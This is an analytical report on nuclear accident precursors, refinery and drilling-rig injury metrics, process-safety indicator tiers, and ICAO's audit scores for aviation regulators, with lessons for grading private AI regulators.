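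The list also offers a rough test of whether precursors predict accidents. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, 18 months before the same kind of failure contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. But the Davis-Besse event scored only 0.001, the lowest score that qualifies as significant. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama (0.4) and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California (0.3), both in the 1970s, scored hundreds of times higher. Analysts calculated all of these scores after the Three Mile Island accident, too late for anyone to use them to anticipate it.

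Recent events have been much milder. In 2024 plants filed 165 reports, of which 24 remained after the first screening and nine were precursors. The NRC added a tenth from an inspection. The loss of grid power at South Texas had the highest individually calculated probability, 4 in a million. For seven of the others the NRC recorded only a white inspection rating, which means a probability between 1 and 10 in a million. It had not yet settled the rating of one more.

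There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the lowest total for any decade in the program's history, and no statistically significant trend within that period. Two were important precursors, both involving a loss of grid power. Emergency generators are the main concern. They accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, tying the record for any three-year period, although the NRC found no statistically significant trend in generator precursors over the decade.

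### What weighting does to a total

A plain count gives a precursor with a 1 in a million probability of core damage the same weight as Davis-Besse. Adding up the probabilities corrects this, but the correction is drastic. A thousand such precursors add up to 0.001, a sixth of the score for Davis-Besse alone.

The NRC publishes a weighted total called the ASP index, which is the sum of the year's precursor probabilities divided by the reactors' combined operating time in years. A fault that lasted several years counts in each of them. The two important precursors make up about 65% of the risk in the 2015–2024 index, and the other 72 make up the rest. In the index for 1999–2018, Davis-Besse alone accounts for about 24% of the risk from 292 precursors.

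Weighting makes the total much less precise than a plain count. If precursors occur independently and at random, the relative standard error of a weighted total is √(Σp²) / Σp, where p is the probability assigned to each precursor. For a plain count of 74 events, the error is 1/√74, or 12%. If the two important precursors had the same probability and the other 72 shared a lower one, the error of the weighted total is about 46%, roughly the same as for a plain count of five events.

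With an error that large, a regulator could cut the true risk by three quarters, and comparing one decade with the next, the improvement might still be hard to tell from chance. These figures are for the whole US industry. A private regulator overseeing a tenth of the reactors would see fewer than one precursor of any kind a year, and an important one about every 50 years.

A few events can reverse the trend in the NRC's reports. Plants had one important precursor in 2003–2009 and seven in 2010–2012, so the NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* found a statistically significant upward trend for the decade ending in 2012. For the decade ending in 2018, the NRC found a statistically significant downward trend. The same seven events produced both results because they fell at the end of the first decade and near the start of the second.

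Governments could instead count precursors separately in each band of severity, as the NRC also does. This prevents one event from outweighing all the others, but somebody must then decide how many minor precursors are as bad as a major one, which the probabilities were meant to determine.

### Estimating accident frequency from precursors

Analysts can also use precursors to estimate how often accidents should happen. They add the probabilities and divide by the reactor-years of operation in which the precursors occurred:

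estimated frequency of core damage = Σp / reactor-years

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the expected number of accidents is the sum, over every condition that could start one, of the probability that the condition occurs times the probability that it then leads to core damage. Precursor analysis replaces the first probability with the operating record and uses a risk model to estimate the second.

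The NRC's first precursor study found 169 precursors in 1969–1979 and estimated 0.0023 accidents per reactor-year, or one every 430 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980–1981 was 0.00016, or one every 6,000 or so. Wheatley and colleagues estimate about 0.00006 for the whole period since 1980, or roughly one every 17,000. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in the 3,440 US reactor-years they cover is 0.2, and the chance of none is 81%. The absence of accidents is consistent with the estimate but does little to confirm it, since the chance of none would still be 54% if the true rate were three times as high.

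One statistical objection is that adding up precursor scores counts the same risk twice. For example, a plant might lose grid power once every 50 years and have a single backup generator that is broken 2% of the time. If both fail together, the core melts. The true accident frequency is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004 a year, so 1,000 reactor-years should bring 0.4 accidents. In that time the plants will lose grid power about 20 times. Each loss scores 0.02, the chance that the generator is broken, for a total of 0.4. The generators will also be broken for about 20 reactor-years in total. Each of those years scores about 0.02, the chance that the grid fails, which adds another 0.4. The combined estimate is 0.8, twice the true figure, because it counts the same combination of failures under both grid losses and generator outages. The thresholds remove some of the excess by leaving out minor events,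 though nobody designed them for that purpose.

A related problem is that Three Mile Island enters the sum as a 1 because the core was damaged, while near-misses are weighted by their probability of core damage. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the relief valve could have closed, which would have given the event a score below 1. Counting it as 1 nearly doubles their estimate for the full US record.

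Shared equipment makes the data look more plentiful than they are. In 2024 one faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania was counted as two precursors, one for each reactor. Counting it twice is reasonable for measuring risk per reactor, but the two precursors are not independent pieces of evidence.

A more fundamental objection is that the estimate depends on the models it is supposed to check. The frequency of power losses and broken generators comes from experience, but the chance that they would have led to core damage comes from the model. If the model is missing a route to an accident, events along that route will get too little weight or none. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the US precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010. These precursors still counted eventually, because analysts can extend a model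 when an event reveals a gap, but gaps that no event has yet revealed continue to affect the estimate.

Some events fall outside the models by design. In November 2017 operators at Prairie Island in Minnesota found that neither of the containment spray pumps on one reactor would have started automatically. Analysts screened the event out because those pumps do not help prevent core damage. They serve the containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping after core damage. In the program's earlier years, analysts also had to set aside many events they could not model. For 1990 they identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. By 1997 this second group had no events.

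The methods have also changed too often for easy comparisons over time. Screening in the 1970s and 1980s usually excluded the failure of a single piece of backup equipment, so the NRC thinks its counts for those years are probably too low, but the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated the danger of some events. Sattison concluded that the program's reports were not an appropriate basis for overall risk trends. The drop in significant precursors from 41 in the first 11 years to one since 2000 seems too large for changes in method to explain entirely, though a twofold change would be much weaker evidence of improvement. The NRC believes that safety improved significantly, but it advises against relying on precursor data alone.

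### The NRC's target of zero significant precursors

The NRC has used the program to judge its own performance as well as the industry's. In its budget documents for Congress, it set a target of zero significant precursors for each fiscal year from 2005 to 2013. It met the target every year, since it had found none after Davis-Besse.

The target gave the same result in good and bad years throughout that period. The seven important precursors of 2010–2012 did not affect it, although the most serious, a valve failure at Browns Ferry, scored 0.0007, not far below the threshold. A companion target allowed no more than one significant adverse trend in the industry's safety performance. The NRC's main precursor measure for that target was the plain count of all precursors, which was flat over the decade while the number of important ones rose.

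The measure is more useful over longer periods. There were four significant precursors in the 13 years from 1990 to 2002 and none in the following 11 years. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of seeing none would have been about 3%. This suggests a real improvement, although the changes in method make that less certain. But a government reviewing a licence every few years could not wait that long.

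The target, like the plant's green ratings, would have shown nothing wrong at Davis-Besse until workers found the cavity. It also gives a regulator a reason to prefer modelling assumptions that keep a score just under the threshold. The NRC has some protection against this because its commissioners moved the program to the research office in 1998 and insisted that it remain independent of licensing. A private regulator that scored its own clients' precursors would need a similar separation.

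By 2018 the number of significant precursors had become one of several inputs to a broader safety goal. The NRC also uses significant precursors in its annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. In fiscal year 2025, it found no event at a commercial nuclear plant that met the criteria for that report.

The NRC has drawn favorable conclusions from different results. In its 2018 report it cited falling precursor rates as evidence that its oversight was effective, and in its 2024 report it cited the absence of any increase. Its oversight may well have been effective in both periods, but we can't tell from precursors alone how much the agency contributed. In both reports the NRC also credits the plants' own risk management. Some of the variation comes from natural events, including tornadoes and an earthquake, which caused 17 of the 48 precursors in 2009–2018 that began with an initiating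 event.

### What the method needs

Weighting precursors requires a good model of the possible routes to an accident. The model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland contains 21,730 basic events, such as component failures and human errors, but Wheatley and colleagues caution that nobody can prove such a model complete.

It also requires failure data for the equipment along each route. In the NRC's models, for instance, an emergency generator is out of service for testing or maintenance 1.48% of the time, or about 130 hours a year. The first precursor analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports and calculated failure rates by comparing the number of failures with the number of times the equipment was called on. They could do this because reporting was compulsory. According to Sattison, compliance is virtually absolute because inspectors are permanently on site and the penalties are severe.

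Finally, designs have to stay similar enough for past failures to be a guide to future ones. US commercial reactors are nearly all of two basic types, so analysts could pool data from many plants. Sattison notes that a model too specific to one plant has too little data behind it, but that analysts learn little about any plant from a model that is too general. They started with one set of event trees for each type of reactor, and did not have models of individual plants until they analysed the events of 1994. They had 15 years to refine their models of reactors that were mostly already built, whereas developers replace AI models within months.

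## Injury rates before the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon disasters

The NRC weights nuclear near-misses by how close they came to damaging a reactor core. For years, oil companies and their regulators relied on a simpler measure, the number of workers who got hurt. BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico both had good injury records before the explosions that killed 26 people in total.

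The usual US measure is the recordable injury rate:

recordable injury rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time workers work in a year. An injury is recordable if it needs more than first aid, limits the person's work, keeps them off work or kills them. The rate doesn't account for severity, so a death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches.

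### Texas City, March 2005

On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit at the Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid flowed through relief valves into a drum, came out of the drum's stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded near occupied trailers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

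In July 2004, managers told a visiting BP executive that the refinery's recordable injury rate was the "best ever". A contractor had died in a fall there two months earlier, and three people died at the site that year. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 had started so well that it might be the best ever.

BP had other figures, which the board and the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) later published. BP set up the panel on the board's recommendation. It is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

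| Texas City | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 607 |
| Safety actions closed (target 90%) | 95% | 79% |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,788 |

Leaks rose by 52%, far more than chance would explain if they occurred independently, although better reporting could account for part of the rise. The closure rate for actions meant to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases fell after BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003, according to the manager responsible. Overdue inspections fell by 78% in the four years before the explosion, from 8,050 in 2000, so a government watching only that number would have seen an improvement.

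Consultants who surveyed 1,080 Texas City employees in late 2004 found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts. The refinery's 2005 business plan warned that someone would probably die at the site in the next 12 to 18 months. Past deaths were enough to predict this, since 23 workers had died there since 1974, or about one every 16 months. The fear of a catastrophe was also well founded, but the injury rate did not indicate that risk.

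BP's refining executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but one of them told the Chemical Safety Board that they held back because injury rates had improved.

### The Deepwater Horizon, April 2010

Five years later, BP was drilling the Macondo well from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned and run by the contractor Transocean. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. Company executives were visiting the rig at the time, partly to commend the crew for having no lost-time injuries, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout*.

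BP's 2009 injury figures for the whole Gulf of Mexico were also good. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) cites an internal BP report that gives a recordable injury rate of 0.9 for BP's own staff and 0.54 for contractors, with no deaths. The report had lines for overdue inspections, completed assessments of major accident risk and the actions that followed from those assessments, but gave no figures for any of these. It had no line for well kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well that can become blowouts if the crew does not stop them in time.

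On March 8, six weeks before the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon's crew was slow to react to a kick. A BP manager later called the response "very poor". According to a presentation by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP investigated the incident only as a geological problem, to reduce lost drilling time. Transocean does not seem to have changed its practices.

Transocean's company-wide record was worse than the rig's. By October 2009 its injury rate was 0.85, just above its target of 0.82, and four people had died. In September 2009 its president, Steven Newman, wrote that he was "not convinced at all that we have the right leading indicators". One of these indicators was the number of safety observations. Everyone on a rig had to hand in a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Some of the crew held back because they feared getting a colleague fired, and the daily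 quota led to unnecessary cards.

In 2010 Transocean's injury rate improved to 0.74, although 11 people had died on its rig. A single disaster barely changes the rate, because 11 deaths add only 0.055 in a company whose staff work 40 million hours a year. Under the company's bonus formula, executives were due 115% of the target payment for safety, but the directors cut this to 67.4% because of the deaths. Transocean still described 2010 as its best year in safety. After a public outcry its chief executive apologized, and the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

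### What the investigators concluded

Both investigations distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, dropped objects and other common accidents that usually hurt one person. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and pressures contained. A company can improve personal safety with protective gear and stricter rules for workers while its pipes corrode.

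The Baker Panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at all five of its US refineries. Explosions are too rare to affect injury rates in a normal year, so the rates mainly reflect how well a company handles minor hazards. The panel thought BP should have known this from three incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. It added that BP was not unusual, since US law required companies to record injuries but not any equivalent measure of process safety.

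The Chemical Safety Board reached the same view and listed other plants that had serious accidents despite good injury records. At a Phillips chemical plant, 23 workers died in 1989 after several million working hours without a lost-time injury. Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion killed seven people there in 2010. These cases show that a plant with a low injury rate can still be very dangerous. Because the list leaves out plants with low rates that never exploded, it can't be used to judge whether plants with low rates are any safer than others.

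Regulators had also used injury rates. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees US workplaces, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The board found in its Texas City report, as quoted by CBS News, that this had drawn attention away from rarer catastrophic risks. OSHA's enforcement director replied that the agency had worked hard to send inspectors where it thought they should be. Offshore, BP and Transocean had collected 15 safety awards, and BP was a finalist for another from the Minerals Management Service, which regulated drilling, according to the trade magazine EHS Today. A government that judged these agencies by injury rates would have relied on the same misleading evidence as the agencies did.

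### Heinrich's ratio

The idea that fewer minor accidents mean fewer major ones comes in large part from H. W. Heinrich's 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich claimed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle. If the ratio were fixed, halving the accidents at the bottom would also halve the major injuries at the top.

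In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety consultant Fred Manuele calls this a myth. He tried to find Heinrich's data and could not. A co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book had not seen the data either and had relied on the earlier editions. Nobody can now check how Heinrich collected or classified the accidents. Other writers have since proposed different numbers. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* describes one pyramid with 600 unsafe acts, 30 near-misses and 10 minor injuries for each major injury.

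Missing data make the ratio impossible to verify but don't show that it is false. Comparing the causes of minor and fatal injuries provides better evidence against it. In *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers*, transport was involved in 40.3% of deaths but only 4.6% of injuries that caused no disability. The number of deaths per minor injury was therefore about 14 times as high in transport accidents as in all others, so no single ratio can describe both groups. A company could prevent many minor injuries without preventing the accidents most likely to kill.

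The same data also partly support Heinrich. Failing to secure equipment or take precautions was the most common unsafe act at every level of severity, from 41% of injuries without disability to 28% of deaths. An older study of 91,773 cases in Pennsylvania, which Manuele cites for another purpose, found hazardous physical conditions behind 92% of non-fatal injuries and 94% of fatal ones. Minor and major accidents look alike if the categories are broad enough, but differences appear when the categories specify what went wrong.

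Heinrich's theory still has defenders, and *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* lists several attempts to confirm or refine it statistically. Some defenders argue that the ratio was only ever meant to compare accidents of the same type. This narrower claim is much more plausible, since the number of ladder falls that cause bruises probably does help predict the number that cause deaths.

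### Why a shared cause matters

A single ratio counts all minor events equally, as a simple count of nuclear precursors does. If some types are more likely than others to lead to a major accident, the total number of minor events can fall even as the risk of a major accident rises.

Suppose a hypothetical plant has 300 slips and trips a year, none of which could cause an explosion, and 20 leaks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. The expected number of explosions is 0.02 a year. If managers halve the slips and trips while leaks rise to 30, total incidents fall by 44%, from 320 to 180, but expected explosions rise by half, to 0.03 a year. Something similar seems to have happened at Texas City.

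Slips don't cause disasters, but injury rates might still be a useful sign of disaster risk if managers who prevent slips also tend to prevent explosions. This argument is reasonable for a company that pays no special attention to its injury rate, but much weaker once bonuses depend on the rate, because managers can then work on reducing injuries separately from preventing explosions. The Baker Panel thought BP's personal safety system was relatively effective but found serious weaknesses in process safety at the same refineries.

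A minor event is therefore most useful as a warning when it is part of a sequence that could lead to the severe outcome. Texas City had many such events. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its measuring instrument in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Eight earlier releases had come from the drum and stack. Three were not recorded in any BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

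These precursors no longer served as warnings because operators had overfilled the tower so often without harm that doing so had become a normal part of starting the unit.

### The four tiers of Recommended Practice 754

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, to develop process safety indicators together. The union left the drafting committee in August 2009 to protest the balance of the committee's membership, according to slides from the Board. API published the standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The current edition dates from August 2021.

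The standard leaves out slips, trips and falls and sorts the remaining events and conditions into four tiers. It did not exist in 2005, but evidence from Texas City fits its categories:

| Tier | What it covers | Example from Texas City | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | The release that exploded in March 2005 | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | The more serious of the 607 leaks in 2004 | Public reporting |
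| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Liquid in the tower above its safe level | Inside the plant |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Overdue inspections and unfinished safety actions | Inside the plant |

This is Heinrich's triangle restricted to events that are more likely to share a cause. AIChE (2016), the professional body for chemical engineers, says that minor incidents come before major ones, so a rise in minor incidents might mean that a major one is imminent. It presents this as a premise of the system, not as a research finding.

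Comparing BP's five refineries is only a crude test of whether leaks predict explosions. Texas City, the refinery that exploded, had 607 losses of containment in 2004. In 2005 Toledo had 99, and none of the other three had more than 17. This is consistent with leaks predicting explosions, but even if the two were unrelated, there would be a one in five chance that the refinery with the most leaks was the one that exploded. Texas City was also a very large site, with more equipment that could leak or explode.

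A proper test would follow many plants for years to see whether those with more Tier 3 and Tier 4 problems later had more Tier 1 releases, controlling for plant size and how carefully each plant reports. A clear result would show that small failures predict larger ones, but not that the pattern extends to disasters that kill dozens of people, since Tier 1 includes releases far smaller than the one at Texas City.

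Tier 4 data also need consistent counting, and BP's own refineries counted differently. Carson counted overdue inspections by piping system and reported 362 at the end of 2005. Toledo counted individual points on the pipes and reported 1,803. Cherry Point reported almost none, but the Baker Panel's consultants found overdue inspections there and doubted that the refinery tested its relief valves often enough.

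The standard is more useful to a plant's own managers than to a government. Tiers 1 and 2 have common definitions and are suitable for comparing companies, but they record releases that have already happened. Tiers 3 and 4 give earlier warnings, but API intends them for use within each plant. The Chemical Safety Board wanted offshore regulators to collect such early indicators across the whole industry, and suggested the number of well kicks and how quickly crews respond to them. A kick can lead to a blowout if the crew doesn't control it in time. A government could use these indicators to compare private regulators only if every company defined a kick in the same way and reported even the kicks that reflected badly on it.

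## Aviation safety indicators and ICAO's grades for national regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, audits each country's aviation regulator and gives it a percentage score. The oil industry has no outside body that does this. Separately, airlines and countries track events such as engine failures or near-collisions against targets and alert levels. The audit score is probably the closest existing model for grading AI regulators, and there are 25 years of accident records to check it against.

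### Indicators, targets and alert levels

A safety performance indicator is a count or rate that an airline or country tracks over time, such as rejected take-offs per 10,000 flights. A target is the value the airline or country hopes to reach by a certain date. An alert level is a value that should prompt an investigation.

ICAO's Safety Management Manual describes a way to derive alert levels from an organization's own record. The safety office takes last year's monthly figures, works out their mean and their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary from month to month), and draws lines one, two and three standard deviations above the mean. Any of these patterns then sets off an alert:

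- one month above the highest line
- two months in a row above the middle line
- three months in a row above the lowest line

Suppose an airline averaged 4 events per 10,000 flights last year, with a standard deviation of 1. The lines lie at 5, 6 and 7. A single month at 7.5 triggers an alert. So do three months at 5.4, 5.2 and 5.6, though none of them would trigger one alone. If the monthly figures follow a bell curve, an airline whose safety has not changed will have a false alarm in about 6% of years.

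A standard deviation of 1 is optimistic for a small airline. Independent events averaging 4 a month have a standard deviation of 2, which puts the alert lines at 6, 8 and 10. If the true rate doubled, the chance of an alert within three months would be only about 60%.

The rule compares an organization with its own past, which would have helped to expose the leak at Davis-Besse. But each bad year raises the next year's alert lines, so a rate that rises slowly can double over several years without setting off an alert.

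Countries do something similar for their whole aviation system. Each must run a state safety programme that sets an "acceptable level of safety performance", the level its authorities agree the system should achieve, expressed as indicators and targets. No single level applies worldwide. A country might choose as its indicators fatal accidents per million departures, runway incidents and the share of planned inspections it completes.

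Each country sets its own acceptable level of safety performance, so whether it reaches that level can't be used to rank it against others. Virginia's original bill had the same weakness, since each verification organization would have proposed its own metrics and target levels. Such indicators are better suited to managing safety than to grading those who manage it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, treats performance-based oversight as a complement to traditional compliance checks.

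### How ICAO scores a regulator

ICAO began its audits in 1999, after accidents rose in the late 1980s and the 1990s. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* covers the audits of 2022 to 2024, which used a list of 790 questions based on international aviation standards. Each question belongs to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation, and to one of eight "critical elements" that ICAO thinks every oversight system needs.

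| Critical element | World average, 2014 | World average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. A regulator with clear functions and enough money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
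| 8. Resolving safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. A country that designs no aircraft, for instance, skips the questions about aircraft design. The result is the effective implementation score:

effective implementation = satisfactory questions / applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a country and auditors are satisfied on 490 of them, the country scores 70%. Every question has the same weight, so where all 790 apply, failing one lowers the score by 0.13 percentage points, whether the fault is an incomplete training record or an airline that nobody has inspected. Recordable injury rates have the same flaw, since they count minor and serious injuries equally.

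ICAO deals with this in two ways. It calculates a separate score for priority questions, those with a significant impact on operational safety. It can also declare a "significant safety concern", typically when a regulator lets an airline or another company operate without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. The declaration is separate from the percentage, so a high average can't cancel it out. ICAO cautions that a declaration means the country's oversight is insufficient, not necessarily that any particular airline or airport is unsafe.

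The world average score was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. ICAO counts 86 countries at 75% or higher. Average scores differ widely among ICAO's seven regions. The overall figures in the table below are simple averages of the eight elements, calculated from the report's regional results.

| Region | Overall, 2014 | Overall, 2024 | Aviation law, 2024 | Resolving safety issues, 2024 |
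|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 72% | 77% | 85% | 70% |
| Middle East | 65% | 75% | 84% | 61% |
| South America | 70% | 73% | 78% | 64% |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 67% | 66% | 75% | 57% |
| Asia and Pacific | 61% | 66% | 69% | 57% |
| Western and Central Africa | 44% | 63% | 83% | 36% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 42% | 61% | 74% | 38% |

Western and Central Africa now scores nearly as well as Europe on having a suitable law, but only about half as well on getting faults fixed. Worldwide, scores on the first five of ICAO's eight elements, which cover laws, organization, staff and guidance, rose by an average of 9.6 points in ten years. Scores on the last three, which cover what the regulator does with them, rose by 3.7. Passing a law is easier than making an airline obey it, and countries also get credit for the law more easily, because ICAO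 can check most legislation and written procedures from its headquarters but usually has to visit to see enforcement.

If a government designed a similar score for AI regulators, the last three elements would deserve the most weight, because a private regulator could produce a full set of policies within weeks of applying for a licence.

### Do higher scores go with fewer accidents?

ICAO classifies effective implementation as a leading indicator because it considers compliance with its standards the key to safe aviation. It also claimed in its first global safety report that the score "was shown to correlate with accident rates" (quoted in Werfelman, 2012, *Monitoring Safety*). By the end of 2010, the audits behind that claim had covered 93% of member countries.

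Most of the apparent correlation between audit scores and accident rates seems to come from Africa. Africa had 16.8 accidents per million departures in 2010, according to Werfelman, against a world average of 4.0. It also had by far the lowest audit scores in 2014, the earliest year in ICAO's comparison. The pattern disappears outside Africa. Latin America and the Caribbean had more accidents per million departures than Asia (5.4 against 3.1), although South America scored higher than Asia and the Pacific (70% against 61%). The comparison is rough, because the regions don't match exactly and the accident figures are from four years before the audit scores.

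Africa allows a second rough check because its scores rose by about 19 points between 2014 and 2024, three times the average rise worldwide. If better scores brought fewer accidents, Africa's accident rate should have fallen faster than the world's. ATC News' *IATA Releases 2025 Safety Report* gives a five-year average of 9.37 accidents per million flights for African airlines, 44% below the 2010 figure. Airline Ratings' *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus* (2025) reports that the world rate fell by 36% between 2010 and 2024, to 2.56. The rate was 1.87 in 2023, so the fall would be 53% if measured to that year. Africa therefore seems to have improved at about the same pace as the world. This is weak evidence against the score, since the African figures come from two organizations with different counting rules and the 2010 rate is based on 17 accidents.

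Testing the score on individual countries is harder still, because accidents are too rare to show whether a country with a score of 80% is safer than one with 70%. The world had 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, ten of them fatal. Across 193 countries, that averages one accident per country every two years and one fatal accident every 19 years. Even for the whole of Africa, the accident rate fell from 12.13 to 7.86 in a single year, and the lower figure represents only seven accidents.

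### Wealth, government and the regulator's own share

Even if the correlation is real, it might have little to do with aviation regulators. *Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) found that airline safety, road deaths and deaths at work are strongly correlated across countries. Countries with less corruption and better education do better on all three. Aviation regulators don't influence road deaths, so something broader must explain at least part of why some countries have safer airlines.

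A country's wealth could affect both its air safety and its regulator's audit results. Richer countries can usually afford newer aircraft, better airports and more training, as well as a regulator that does well in audits. In a 2010 paper in the journal *Transportation Science*, Arnold Barnett sorted countries into four groups by income and life expectancy and compared airline passengers' risk of death across the groups. In a later article for the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes air safety, he reported that the least developed countries were falling behind the rest.

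The audit score also reflects how well a country is governed in general. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate countries on, among other things, government effectiveness, which covers the quality of public services and the civil service, and regulatory quality, which covers a government's ability to make and carry out sound rules. Countries that rate well on these indicators tend to have higher ICAO scores, and government effectiveness accounts for a notable part of the difference in scores between countries. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) analyses this relationship with structural equation modelling, which estimates relationships between qualities, such as good governance, that researchers can observe only through several imperfect measures.

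The score's link with governance is mildly encouraging, because a real measure of regulatory competence ought to be higher in countries with competent governments. But it also means that a researcher who finds fewer accidents in high-scoring countries has to show that the score helps predict accidents even when wealth and governance are known. The best design would follow the same countries for many years and test whether accidents fell more in countries whose scores rose than in similar countries whose scores did not.

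An airline passenger choosing between two countries needs a score that predicts safety, whether that safety comes from good regulators or good infrastructure. But a government deciding whether to renew a regulator's licence needs to know what the regulator contributed. Differences in wealth, courts and civil service probably produce much of the correlation between scores and safety across countries, and private AI regulators in the same country would share all three. Even a strong international correlation would therefore be little help in identifying the best of five private regulators in California.

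ICAO's own argument that its audits improved safety has the same problem. It compares actual fatal accidents since 1999 with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 to today's traffic. Actual accidents are well below the projection, but the projection assumes that aviation would have stopped getting safer in 1999 without the audits. ICAO also acknowledges that technology and other oversight measures contributed to the difference.

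### The Boeing 737 MAX and the Jeju Air crash

Regulators with excellent reputations have had serious failures. The United States scored well above the world average in ICAO's grades, yet the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a flight control system, MCAS, that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

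*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of Hadfield and Clark's paper, traces the suspected cause to how the FAA delegated its work. Before 2004 the FAA appointed individual engineers inside manufacturers to check products on its behalf. The company paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. Under the later system the FAA delegated to the company as an organization, made spot checks and had little direct oversight of the people doing the work. An inquiry in 2015 had already found that oversight of this system was not based on risk and focused on minimal checklists and minor paperwork errors.

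ICAO's seventh critical element covers the surveillance of people to whom a regulator has delegated its functions, but a regulator can have a documented process for this and still look at the wrong things. Experts also disagreed about how bad the FAA's certification process was. A panel appointed after the crashes called it "effective" while urging further safety measures, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

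South Korea is an even starker case. It scored close to 99% in an ICAO audit in 2008. On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 struck birds while approaching Muan airport, landed with its wheels up, ran off the end of the runway and hit a concrete structure that supported a navigation antenna. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. The structure had been there since the airport opened in 2007, a year before the audit.

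ICAO's questions cover bird hazards and the safety areas beyond runways, both common weak points. ICAO reports that 57% of countries have not fully regulated these safety areas or ensured that airports have them. Its auditors check whether a regulator has the rules, staff and procedures to certify airports, but they do not inspect every airport, so a country with a high score can still have a dangerous object near a runway.

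The score may still be useful despite these two cases. Suppose that countries with high scores handle 80% of the world's flights and have a quarter of the accident rate of the others. If each of their flights carries one unit of risk, then for every 100 flights worldwide, the high scorers account for 80 × 1 = 80 units and the rest for 20 × 4 = 80. Half of all accidents would then happen under highly rated regulators, even though the score predicted accident rates very well. Judging the score by disasters in well-rated countries therefore requires also counting the flights that landed safely.

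Either the MAX or the Muan case is enough to show that a regulator can do well in ICAO's audits and still miss a fatal hazard. The reason appears to be that the audits mostly check the regulator's system for finding hazards, and seldom check whether that system finds them. An AI regulator might similarly have a flawless procedure for reviewing safety tests and still approve a dangerous model.

The MAX crashes also show why it is hard to correlate scores with accidents. The aircraft belonged to an Indonesian and an Ethiopian airline, so statistics that assign accidents to the airline's home country count the crashes against Indonesia and Ethiopia rather than the country whose regulator approved the design. AI models are also used across borders, so a failure of oversight in California could first cause harm in a country that had no part in approving the model.

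### Old scores and postponed audits

South Korea's 2008 score was 16 years old at the time of the crash. Of the 187 countries that ICAO has ever audited, 28 have had no audit or follow-up activity since it moved to its current system, a transition it dates to 2014, so their scores are based on work at least a decade old.

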